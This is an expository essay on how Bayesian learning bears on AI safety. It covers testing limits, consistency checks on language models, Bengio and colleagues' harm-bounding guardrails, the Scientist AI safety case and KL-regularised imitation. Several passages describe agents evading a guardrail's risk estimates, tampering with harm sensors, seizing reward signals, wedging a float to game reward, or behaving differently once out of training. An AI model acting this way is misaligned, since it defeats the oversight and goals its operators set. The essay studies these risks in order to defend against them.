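Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible by then. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that when enough tests can be run, other doubts matter more, such as whether the testing equipment reliably recognises a wrong answer. For an AI agent, the simulator is also a model of the environment. If the simulator and the learner are wrong about a valve in the same way, running more tests won't reveal the mistake.

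According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its strictest safety level, but notes that such testing can't easily demonstrate very high reliability.

### From tested cases to their neighbours

Suppose a predictor estimates the chance of a spill at every valve setting from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). An engineer tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and finds that its error at these settings is never more than 0.01. These 101 tests alone don't limit the error at an untested setting such as 0.305, where the prediction could be 0 and the true chance 1.

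Now suppose that neither the prediction nor the true chance can change by more than 2 per unit of the setting. Every setting is within 0.005 of a tested one, and over that distance each of the two can change by at most 2 × 0.005 = 0.01. In the worst case they move in opposite directions, so at every setting

error ≤ tested error + 0.01 + 0.01

If the error is at most 0.01 in every test, the predictor is within 0.03 of the truth everywhere. The constraint lets 101 tests bound the error in infinitely many settings, which testing alone could not do.

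But half of this constraint is about the environment. An engineer might prove, by examining the program, that L never changes faster than the limit. If a worn seal gives way at a setting of 0.3037, however, the true chance jumps there, and a proof about L can't rule that out. The engineer needs some other reason, such as knowledge of how seals behave, to believe that S changes slowly too.

Engineers also can't see S directly. Measuring a chance near one half to within 0.01, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 10,000 openings at each setting, or about a million for all 101 settings. Even then, a bound of 0.03 is far too loose to show that a failure rate is below one in a million.

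The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of inputs. With six inputs instead of one, the same spacing requires 101^6 tests, or about a trillion. If each input can change both L and S at the same rate as before, the possible changes add up, and the allowance rises from 0.02 to 0.12. To keep it at 0.02, the engineer must place the tests six times closer together, which requires about 47 quadrillion tests.

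A stronger constraint would reduce the number of tests. If each of the six inputs contributed separately to the chance of a spill, in both L and S, and these contributions added up, about 600 tests would cover them all, though the errors would add up too. But this assumes much more about the environment, and the assumption would be false if, for example, heat damaged the seal only at high pressure.

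Bayes' law lets an engineer reason from one record to another, although it doesn't limit how far L can be from S. A hundred openings of a valve can produce 2^100 different records of spills and clean openings, or about 10^30. Suppose an engineer knows that the valve agent follows Bayes' law exactly, starting with a probability of 0.2 for "faulty". Because the agent's hypotheses treat the openings as independent, its prediction after a hundred openings depends only on how many spilled. The engineer can calculate all 101 possible predictions without running the agent.

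The agent puts the probability of another spill below 0.12 after 26 or fewer spills, and above 0.48 after 29 or more. Only 27 and 28 spills give anything in between, so the agent will usually be badly wrong about a worn valve that spills three times in ten. The engineer can find this out before the agent touches a valve, and can then add a hypothesis. Bayes' law lets the engineer calculate the agent's predictions in advance, even when they are bad, which may be more useful for safety than protection from Dutch books. This benefit shrinks as the list of hypotheses grows, because nobody can do the exact calculation for hundreds of valves that affect one another.

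### When obeying a constraint is evidence

A constraint can be useful even if an engineer can't deduce anything about untested cases from it. Suppose an engineer gives a learner a 0.5 probability of being reasonable in Holtman's sense, and 99 per cent of reasonable learners satisfy some constraint. If the engineer then proves that this learner satisfies it, how much that probability should change depends on what share of unreasonable learners also satisfy it.

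| Unreasonable learners that satisfy the constraint | Probability of "reasonable" if the learner satisfies it | Probability of "reasonable" if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If 10 per cent of unreasonable learners satisfy the constraint, proof that a learner satisfies it raises the probability that the learner is reasonable from 0.5 to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.10), or 0.91. If 90 per cent satisfy it, the probability rises only to 0.52, so the proof is hardly worth the effort. A violation would still lower the probability to 0.09. A constraint can therefore help identify unreasonable learners even when satisfying it is only weak evidence that a learner is reasonable.

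The percentages should describe learners that have already passed the other tests. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 unreasonable learners violate a constraint, and that a benchmark catches 890 of those 900 and 50 of the 100 that satisfy the constraint. Of the 60 unreasonable learners that remain, 50 satisfy the constraint, or 83 per cent. If the engineer gives a learner that has passed the benchmark a 0.5 probability of being reasonable, a proof that it satisfies the constraint raises this only to 0.54, because the constraint detects mostly the same faults as the benchmark.

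Almost any learner's updates follow Bayes' law for some set of expectations, so testing whether a learner follows it provides evidence only if the engineer fixes the learner's prior and expectations in advance.

Even then, checking for violations of the law detects only some faults. A program that divides by zero or counts the same observation twice will usually violate it, but one with the wrong hypotheses can obey it perfectly, as the valve agent does. If 40 per cent of the faults that a benchmark misses are mistakes in the calculation and the rest are bad hypotheses, a proof of exact conditioning raises the engineer's probability from 0.5 to about 0.62. The increase would be smaller if good learners often broke the law too, as SafeBayes does when it deliberately weakens the evidence.

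Measurements on language models don't yet provide these percentages. Imran and colleagues found a link between benchmark scores and consistency with Bayes' law, which suggests that worse learners depart from the law more often. But an engineer could already identify the worse learners from their scores. The engineer still needs to know whether, among models with the same score, the more consistent ones make fewer mistakes on other tasks.

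### Finding errors without knowing the answers

Engineers can often find violations without knowing the right answers, which is useful because violations are so informative. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for questions whose true answers must be related in a known way. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup, it should give the team at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of its answers is wrong, although the check can't show which. Checks like this can expose mistakes in a system that is better at its task than any person, as well as mistakes about actions too dangerous to try.

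Chess is a test case because programs play it far better than people. Leela Chess Zero rates each position from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game. Fluri and colleagues rotated or mirrored 200,000 such positions. The rating changed by more than 0.25 for 0.6 per cent of them, and by more than 0.75 for 0.02 per cent. When the program searched eight times as many positions for each rating, changes this large became only 3 to 6.6 times rarer.

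A program that repeatedly altered positions to make Leela's ratings disagree found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling did. Similarly, an agent's planner that searches for the highest predicted reward can find the rare cases where L is too optimistic.

Fluri and colleagues also asked two language models of the time to forecast events and counted how often the answers strongly violated four rules.

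| What the answers should satisfy | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite have probabilities that sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Totals never fall and records never get worse over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last rule is Bayes' law with the division removed. GPT-4 did much better than the older model on the other three rules, but only slightly better on this one. The rows aren't fully comparable, because a strong violation of the first two rules means a gap of more than 0.2 between probabilities, while for Bayes' law a gap of 0.04 between the two products is enough. Randomness in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the test of reworded questions.

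Reducing one kind of inconsistency did not reduce the others. Instructions to consider the opposite question reduced GPT-4's violations of the first rule from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but its violations rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent for reworded questions and from 58.8 to 68.6 per cent for Bayes' law. The last increase is five sets of questions out of 51, so it may be due to chance.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They applied ten checks to forecasters built from eight language models, and measured each inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee from it. The events had already happened, so the researchers could also calculate each forecaster's Brier score, which is the average squared error of its forecasts. In the table below, a correlation of 1 would mean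 that forecasters with smaller inconsistencies always had proportionally smaller errors.

| Measure compared with forecasting error | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions based on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A) is the weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
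| Errors on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The first row is the product rule, from which Bayes' law follows. It tracked accuracy better than the exam did, which is some evidence that a probabilistic constraint can be more informative than an ordinary benchmark. The third row is the martingale property for a forecaster that plans to condition on B. It tracked accuracy poorly here, though the correlation was 0.77 on the questions from websites when Paleka and colleagues used their other measure of inconsistency. They warn that they tested few forecasters, and that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. They also left out forecasters that did worse than guessing.

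Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, even though the two are correlated. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers to remove the guaranteed profit. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other checks. A forecaster can also pass three of the ten checks by answering 50 per cent to every question. If developers train models to pass a check, more bad models will pass it, so passing will be weaker evidence that a model is good.

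Later models still fail such checks. On more than half the pairs of opposite events, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, gave probabilities at least as inconsistent as 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models about sets of events based on stock returns and calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee. They found substantial incoherence, and more of it when the events had more complicated logical relationships. Irrelevant details in a question could increase the incoherence tenfold.

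The coherence a model needs also depends on how an agent uses it. Filbry and colleagues treat coherence within one conversation as a weaker requirement than coherence across separate ones, and an agent that requests each prediction in a new conversation needs a model that meets the stronger requirement. A model that passes every check may still make mistakes that the checks missed. For example, a model that assigns zero probability to any valve spilling will give coherent answers about valves, even though some valves do spill.

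### From an exact proof to a running program

A proof about a learner applies to a mathematical description, but the plant runs a program that may only approximate it. Suppose the valve agent's program stores probabilities as ordinary 32-bit numbers. After about 65 spills in a row, the probability of "sound" becomes so small that the program rounds it to zero. With exact arithmetic, the agent would favour "sound" again after fewer than 200 clean openings in a row, but the program never will, because conditioning can't raise a probability from zero. A programmer can prevent this by storing the logarithm of the odds, but couldn't learn from the proof that this is necessary.

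Holtman allows for a learner that only approximates a constraint, but small errors can accumulate. If every update multiplies the odds by a factor that is 1 per cent too large, the odds will be about 21,000 times too large after 1,000 updates. If each factor is equally likely to be 1 per cent too large or too small, independently of the others, the errors mostly cancel and the odds will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.4. So limiting the error in each update is not enough without knowing something about how the errors combine.

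The acceptable error also depends on what is at stake. A program whose probabilities are always within 0.0001 of the exact answer is good enough for deciding whether to fill a tank or call a technician. But suppose an accident would cause a loss a million times the value of a filling. The program could give the accident a probability of zero when the exact answer is 0.0001, and so ignore an expected loss equal to the value of 100 fillings.

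It may be unclear which of a trained network's probabilities a constraint applies to. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* reports that, early in a game, the beliefs researchers read from a model's internal activity followed Bayes' law much more closely than the model's stated beliefs did. An engineer who checks only the internal beliefs could place too much confidence in the model's answers to users.

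Proofs can also contain mistakes or rest on false assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. They argued that a proof is evidence that a program is perfect in some respect, but doesn't directly support any particular failure rate above zero.

Tests can justify much more confidence in a program when there is also evidence that it never fails. Suppose an engineer with a proof gives a probability of 0.5 that a program never fails in the relevant way. If the program can fail, the engineer considers every failure rate equally likely. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the probability that it never fails rises to 0.999, so the chance that it will ever fail is at most about 0.001. If the engineer had instead assumed from the start that the program could fail, the same 1,000 trials would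 leave only about a 0.001 chance of getting through the next million without a failure.

This result depends on flawed programs failing often enough for the tests to catch them. If every flawed program failed only once in a million trials, 1,000 successes would leave the probability of perfection at 0.50. Confidence in the program would then have to come almost entirely from the proof, and the engineer would need good reasons for trusting it.

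Trustworthy proofs are easier to obtain for simple programs. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system for it. A short list of hypotheses and exact conditioning would make a learner easier to verify, but might make it worse at predicting a complicated plant.

Engineers can avoid some of this trade-off by pairing a complex learner with a simple safety device. The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and John Rushby studied systems with two channels, one of them simple enough that it might be perfect. As *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains, this arrangement leads to a formula that any engineer can calculate. Suppose the valve agent makes a mistake that would overflow the tank once in 10,000 fillings, and a simple switch should then shut the inlet. If the engineer gives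 a 1 in 1,000 chance that the switch's design has any flaw, and its parts don't break, the chance of an overflow at the next filling is at most

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

The engineer can multiply these numbers only if the doubts about the learner and the switch are independent. If both designs rely on the same mistaken drawing of the tank, the learner may misjudge the water level just when the switch is in the wrong place to stop the flow.

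## Safety guarantees that assume a Bayesian learner

A guardrail can also use the learner's own probabilities. Before each action, a separate program uses the learner's posterior to estimate how likely the action is to cause harm, and blocks the action if the risk is too high. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proved that such a guardrail can come with a safety guarantee, assuming that the learner follows Bayes' law and gives the true theory of its environment a prior above zero.

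### From an average to a cautious bound

Suppose the valve agent has three theories about a seal, and each gives a different chance that the next opening will flood the plant.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of a flood | Posterior × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound seal | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| worn seal | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| cracked seal | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.044, the risk that an ordinary Bayesian would use. But if the seal is cracked, the real risk is 0.4, about nine times as high. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right but can be outvoted by the others. If the committee adopts the highest figure that any member gives, it can't underestimate the risk, but then one member with a far-fetched theory can block every action. A useful bound has to drop implausible theories without dropping the true one.

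This is easiest when the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The posterior of the true theory then approaches 1, so it eventually exceeds and stays above the posterior of every other theory. From then on, the guardrail can pick the theory with the largest product and use that theory's chance of harm as the bound. Any theory with a smaller posterior than the true one but at least as large a product must give harm a higher chance. In the table, the guardrail picks the cracked seal, and the bound is 0.4.

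We can't tell from the record whether that time has come. If the chance of a flood were 0.2 under the theory that the seal is sound, that theory's product would be 0.12, and the guardrail would use 0.2 even if the seal was cracked. An agent's observations are also rarely independent, because earlier results affect which actions it tries next.

For dependent data, the guardrail keeps a theory if

posterior of the theory ≥ α × (total posterior of that theory and all likelier ones)

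where the designer chooses α between 0 and 1. The bound is the highest chance of harm that any kept theory gives. The sound seal always stays. The worn seal stays if 0.3 is at least 0.9α, so α can be no more than 1/3. The cracked seal stays only if α is at most 0.1. With α at 0.2 the bound is therefore 0.01, and with α at 0.1 or less it is 0.4.

The choice of α depends on how strong a guarantee the designer wants. Let δ be an acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

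α < δ × prior of the true theory

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail keeps the true theory at every time step, and the bound never falls below the real risk of any action. Suppose the three theories started out equally likely and δ is 0.05. Then α must be below 1/60, so the cracked seal stays and the bound is 0.4. To drop it now, the designer would have to raise α above 0.1, and the guarantee would then hold with a probability below 70 per cent. It would be better to collect more evidence. A test result seven times as probable under the other two theories would take the cracked seal's posterior just below 1/60, and the bound could then fall to 0.01.

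A simpler version of the bound keeps every theory and divides the largest product by δ times the prior of the true theory. Here that gives 0.04 / 0.0167, or 2.4, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1.

### Why the true theory seldom drops out

The proof follows the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior, which rises when that theory loses ground. Each observation multiplies the reciprocal by

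(probability the learner gave the observation) / (probability the true theory gave it)

To find the average change, we weight each possible observation by its probability under the true theory. That probability cancels, leaving the sum of the learner's own probabilities, which is at most 1, so the reciprocal never rises on average.

For example, the original valve agent has a prior of 0.2 for "faulty", so the reciprocal starts at 5. A spill lowers it to 1.8 and a clean opening raises it to 8.2. If the valve is faulty, it spills half the time, so the average is still 5.

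The last step of the argument uses an inequality that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If a quantity is never negative and doesn't rise on average, the chance that it ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. Bengio and colleagues compare such a quantity to a share price. If a share had more than a 5 per cent chance of multiplying its price by 20, an investor could expect a profit from buying it and waiting. The valve agent's reciprocal therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 100, which would mean a posterior of 0.01 for "faulty". This holds however long the agent runs and however it chooses its actions.

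The argument doesn't require the agent to follow Bayes' law exactly. If the agent multiplies its odds by only the square root of the Bayesian factor, the reciprocal averages 4.6 after one opening. Raising the factor to any other fixed power between 0 and 1 also keeps the average from rising. If the agent squares the factor instead, the average is 7.6, and the proof no longer works. So this guarantee covers learners that underreact to evidence but not ones that overreact. When a learner underreacts, though, false theories that predict harm take longer to drop out.

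### Guardrails on an exploding machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Ten yes-or-no features describe each arm, and a hidden list determines which features raise the reward. The agent sees the features but must infer the list from noisy rewards. It starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 choices, and a 10 per cent risk at each of them would give a 93 per cent chance of an explosion.

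Across 10,000 episodes, the guardrail for dependent data prevented most explosions when α was close to 0, but it rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little reward. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values, it performed similarly to a guardrail that used the ordinary Bayesian average, with more explosions in some settings and fewer in others.

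The guarantee holds only at the cautious end of this range. Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95 per cent guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. At larger values the bound covered the real risk more often than the theory guaranteed, but mainly for the safer actions. When an action had a real risk of one half, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated that risk. The learner in this experiment could calculate its posterior exactly, and the true list was always among its hypotheses, but the cautious bound still had no clear advantage over the average at the settings where the agent could earn much.

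### What the bound assumes

The guarantee fails if the true theory isn't on the list. Suppose the valve spills a quarter of the time, a rate between those the original valve agent considers. After 100 openings with 25 spills, the agent's probability for "faulty" has fallen to 0.005. A guardrail with α at 0.009, small enough for a nominal 95 per cent guarantee, drops the "faulty" theory and bounds the chance of another spill at 0.1.

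A longer list is more likely to contain the truth, but it usually leaves the true theory with a smaller prior, so α has to be smaller too. The designer can only guess how small, because they don't know which theory is true. Suppose the designer uses Solomonoff's prior and the true program is 20 bits long. A 95 per cent guarantee then needs α to be below about one in 21 million. Another program might copy the true one but add, in another 15 bits, that the next opening will flood the plant. Like the untested exception to the pump rule, this addition divides the program's weight by only 32,768, so the guardrail keeps the program and blocks the opening.

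Other additions can make calling a technician look just as dangerous. Later openings take more bits to specify, so such additions become rarer, but with this α the guardrail keeps nearly any addition of up to 24 bits. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating safe behaviour. Until somebody solves it, the bound seems practical only for a short list of theories that an engineer can defend individually.

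It is also harder to calculate than an average. An error of 0.0001 in one theory's posterior changes the average risk by at most about 0.0001, but it can remove the true theory from a set that should include every theory with a posterior above 0.00005. Before every action, the guardrail must also search the theories it has kept for the one that predicts the highest risk. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks for both tasks, and acknowledge that an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the networks underestimate.

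Someone also has to define harm. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio proposed that a learner should interpret definitions written in ordinary language and assign a probability to each reading. A cautious guardrail could then block an action that is harmful on any plausible reading.

An agent might tamper with the sensor that records harm, which creates another ambiguity. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when the sensor reports it. The two make the same predictions as long as the sensor works, so no evidence can distinguish them, and both will usually remain in consideration if α is small enough. If the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. But after a successful attempt, the record would fit the theory about reports better.

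### A predictor with no stake in the results

Bengio has since made the Bayesian posterior the basis of a larger programme at LawZero, a nonprofit. He and his co-authors proposed the programme's central design, the Scientist AI, in 2025. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain that a system's agency depends on what it can do, how far it pursues goals, and how intelligent it is. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

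*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal safety case for the part of the design that makes predictions. This predictor learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language. Most texts enter its record as claims somebody made, with the source and date. If an engineer writes that a valve is sound, the predictor has to explain why the engineer wrote this. The valve may be sound, but there are other possible explanations. The predictor is meant to estimate how likely a claim is to be true rather than repeat it.

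Training must also give the predictor no reward for the effects of its answers. The paper expresses this as a symmetry condition and illustrates it with a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step, partly in response to the published forecast. A predictor that meets the condition can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it must treat positive and negative numbers as mirror images. It could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the environment has.

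The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The paper groups randomly initialised predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Nobody has measured either number for a real system. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a predictor could cause the kind of harm they consider only if it underestimated risk in a coordinated way over many questions. They expect C to be small because training does not directly reward such behaviour.

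The inequality is simple algebra, so the safety case depends on those two expectations. The argument for a small C is the weaker one. Dangerous predictors might share a feature, such as skill at planning, that also helps them score well in training. A predictor that could recognise training might also behave differently afterwards. LawZero has reported that language models with 8 to 32 billion weights can detect disturbances to their internal activity, including a kind that developers use in training. This makes the possibility harder to dismiss, though it doesn't show that any model behaves differently when it detects training.

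Even if both numbers are small, the theorem covers less than the earlier harm bound. It measures danger by the posterior rather than the true theory, so for the three seals it would use a risk of 0.044 even if the real risk were 0.4. It also leaves out harm from mistakes due to too little data or computation, because it is about predictors that act as if they had a hidden goal. For example, it would not cover a valve agent that floods a plant because it has the wrong hypotheses.

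Bengio and colleagues also assume realizability, arguing that language, mathematics and computer code can together express every known scientific theory. They accept that nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, but expect more computation to bring approximations closer to it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the same kind of mathematics can produce an agent with similar guarantees. The 2026 safety case covers only the predictor and leaves agents built from it to other work.

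### Staying close to a Bayesian imitator

Designers can also use a Bayesian learner to imitate people whose behaviour they trust. They then train an agent to earn reward but penalise it for departing from the imitator. The penalty is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's behaviour from the imitator's. Developers of language models commonly use a base model that only predicts text as the imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this method can fail when the imitator is Bayesian.

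Suppose a trusted operator never switches off an alarm. The operator's past actions don't prove this, so the imitator gives switching off the alarm a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the operator, because the agent sometimes switches off the alarm. Training on the operator's actions raises the probability the imitator gives to what the operator does, but it can't justify giving zero probability to everything the operator hasn't done.

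An agent that seeks reward can exploit these small probabilities. Cohen and colleagues analyse an imitator that weights programs by Solomonoff's prior. For every program that imitates the operator, there is a slightly longer one that does the same until some event first happens, then does whatever earns nearly the most reward. If the extra code takes 30 bits, the longer program has about a billionth of the shorter one's weight, and data from before the event can't reduce this fraction.

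Once the event occurs, the agent can act like the programs that switch. Its total divergence from the imitator is then at most about 30 bits, however long it continues, or 0.00003 bits per action over a million actions. A longer record helps only by making unprecedented events harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows extremely slowly. Such an agent is dangerous if it can get nearly the highest possible reward only by behaving badly, for example by taking control of the reward signal, and is capable enough to find out how.

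Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in written conversations, while Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the imitator. The agent's reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded, and an empty reply earned 0.5 out of 1. They limited the agent's total divergence from the imitator to 10 or 20 nats per conversation, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. With the larger limit, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing either. With the smaller limit, the agent was silent less consistently.

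A limit of 10 nats roughly allows the agent to adopt behaviour that has a one in 22,000 chance under the imitator. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher this silent. Another language model compared pairs of transcripts and chose Mixtral's own teaching as better than the agent's in 85 per cent of pairs with the smaller limit and 89 per cent with the larger.

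The agent incurred most of the penalty for silence at the start and could then stay silent with little further penalty, much as in the proof. But the experiment didn't test the claim that behaviour earning nearly the highest reward is generally simple. Mixtral is also not an exact Bayesian, and a silent teacher is far from a catastrophe. The experiment makes the mechanism plausible in practice, but it doesn't show how serious the problem would be in a more capable agent.

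### Asking for help when theories disagree

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a cautious imitator that uses the same rule for keeping theories as the harm bound. It gives each action the lowest probability that any kept theory assigns to it, whereas the harm bound takes the highest chance of harm. Suppose one kept theory assigns probability 0.9 to the operator opening a valve and 0.1 to the operator calling a technician, while the other assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator then opens the valve with probability 0.6, calls the technician with probability 0.1, and asks a person what to do with the remaining probability of 0.3.

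If the cautious imitator keeps the true theory of the operator, it never gives an action a higher probability than the operator would. An agent's divergence from the operator is therefore no greater than its divergence from the imitator. If the operator would never switch off the alarm, the imitator gives that action a probability of zero, and so must any agent whose divergence from the imitator is finite.

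The agent should need less help over time. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that if you cube the agent's probability of asking at each step and add up the results, the total is finite. The number of requests can still be unlimited. For example, if the probability at step t were 1 divided by the square root of t, it would fall to 0.001 by the millionth step, but the agent would have asked about 2,000 times by then. The agent also needs someone available to answer, and it must be safe to wait for the answer. An agent controlling a valve that asks for help while a tank is filling may get the answer too late.

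No practical version exists yet. Designers could try replacing the kept theories with several trained models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. Staying close to human behaviour would also limit how far the agent could surpass people. Cohen and colleagues accept this limit because they want an agent that is fairly capable and not catastrophic.

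### What better learning cannot fix

Holtman lists learning failure as one of three ways an agent might damage its safety interlocks. The agent might also have an incentive to do something else that damages them, or a random exploratory action might break them. A guardrail can check an exploratory action like any other, but if it blocks the action, the agent doesn't get the evidence that could show the action to be safe. If the guardrail forbids opening the valve while the seal might be cracked, somebody has to inspect the seal another way.

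The main risk in Holtman's paper is that people specify the goal wrongly or incompletely. Suppose a designer rewards the valve agent whenever a float in the tank is high. If the agent learns that it can wedge the float in place, it can earn the reward with an empty tank. A more accurate predictor makes this trick easier to discover. A guardrail would help only if its definition of harm covered the trick, and Bengio and colleagues concede in their 2026 paper that writing a definition that holds up against such tricks might amount to solving the alignment problem.

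One of Holtman's own designs limits the damage without improving either the predictor or the goal. The agent plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, even though it will go on acting after that. It therefore never develops new abilities that would help it only after those steps, and its designers needn't worry as much about how the reward function treats the distant future. People would also have an advantage in a conflict with such an agent. But the agent will still wedge the float if doing so increases its reward within the steps it plans for.
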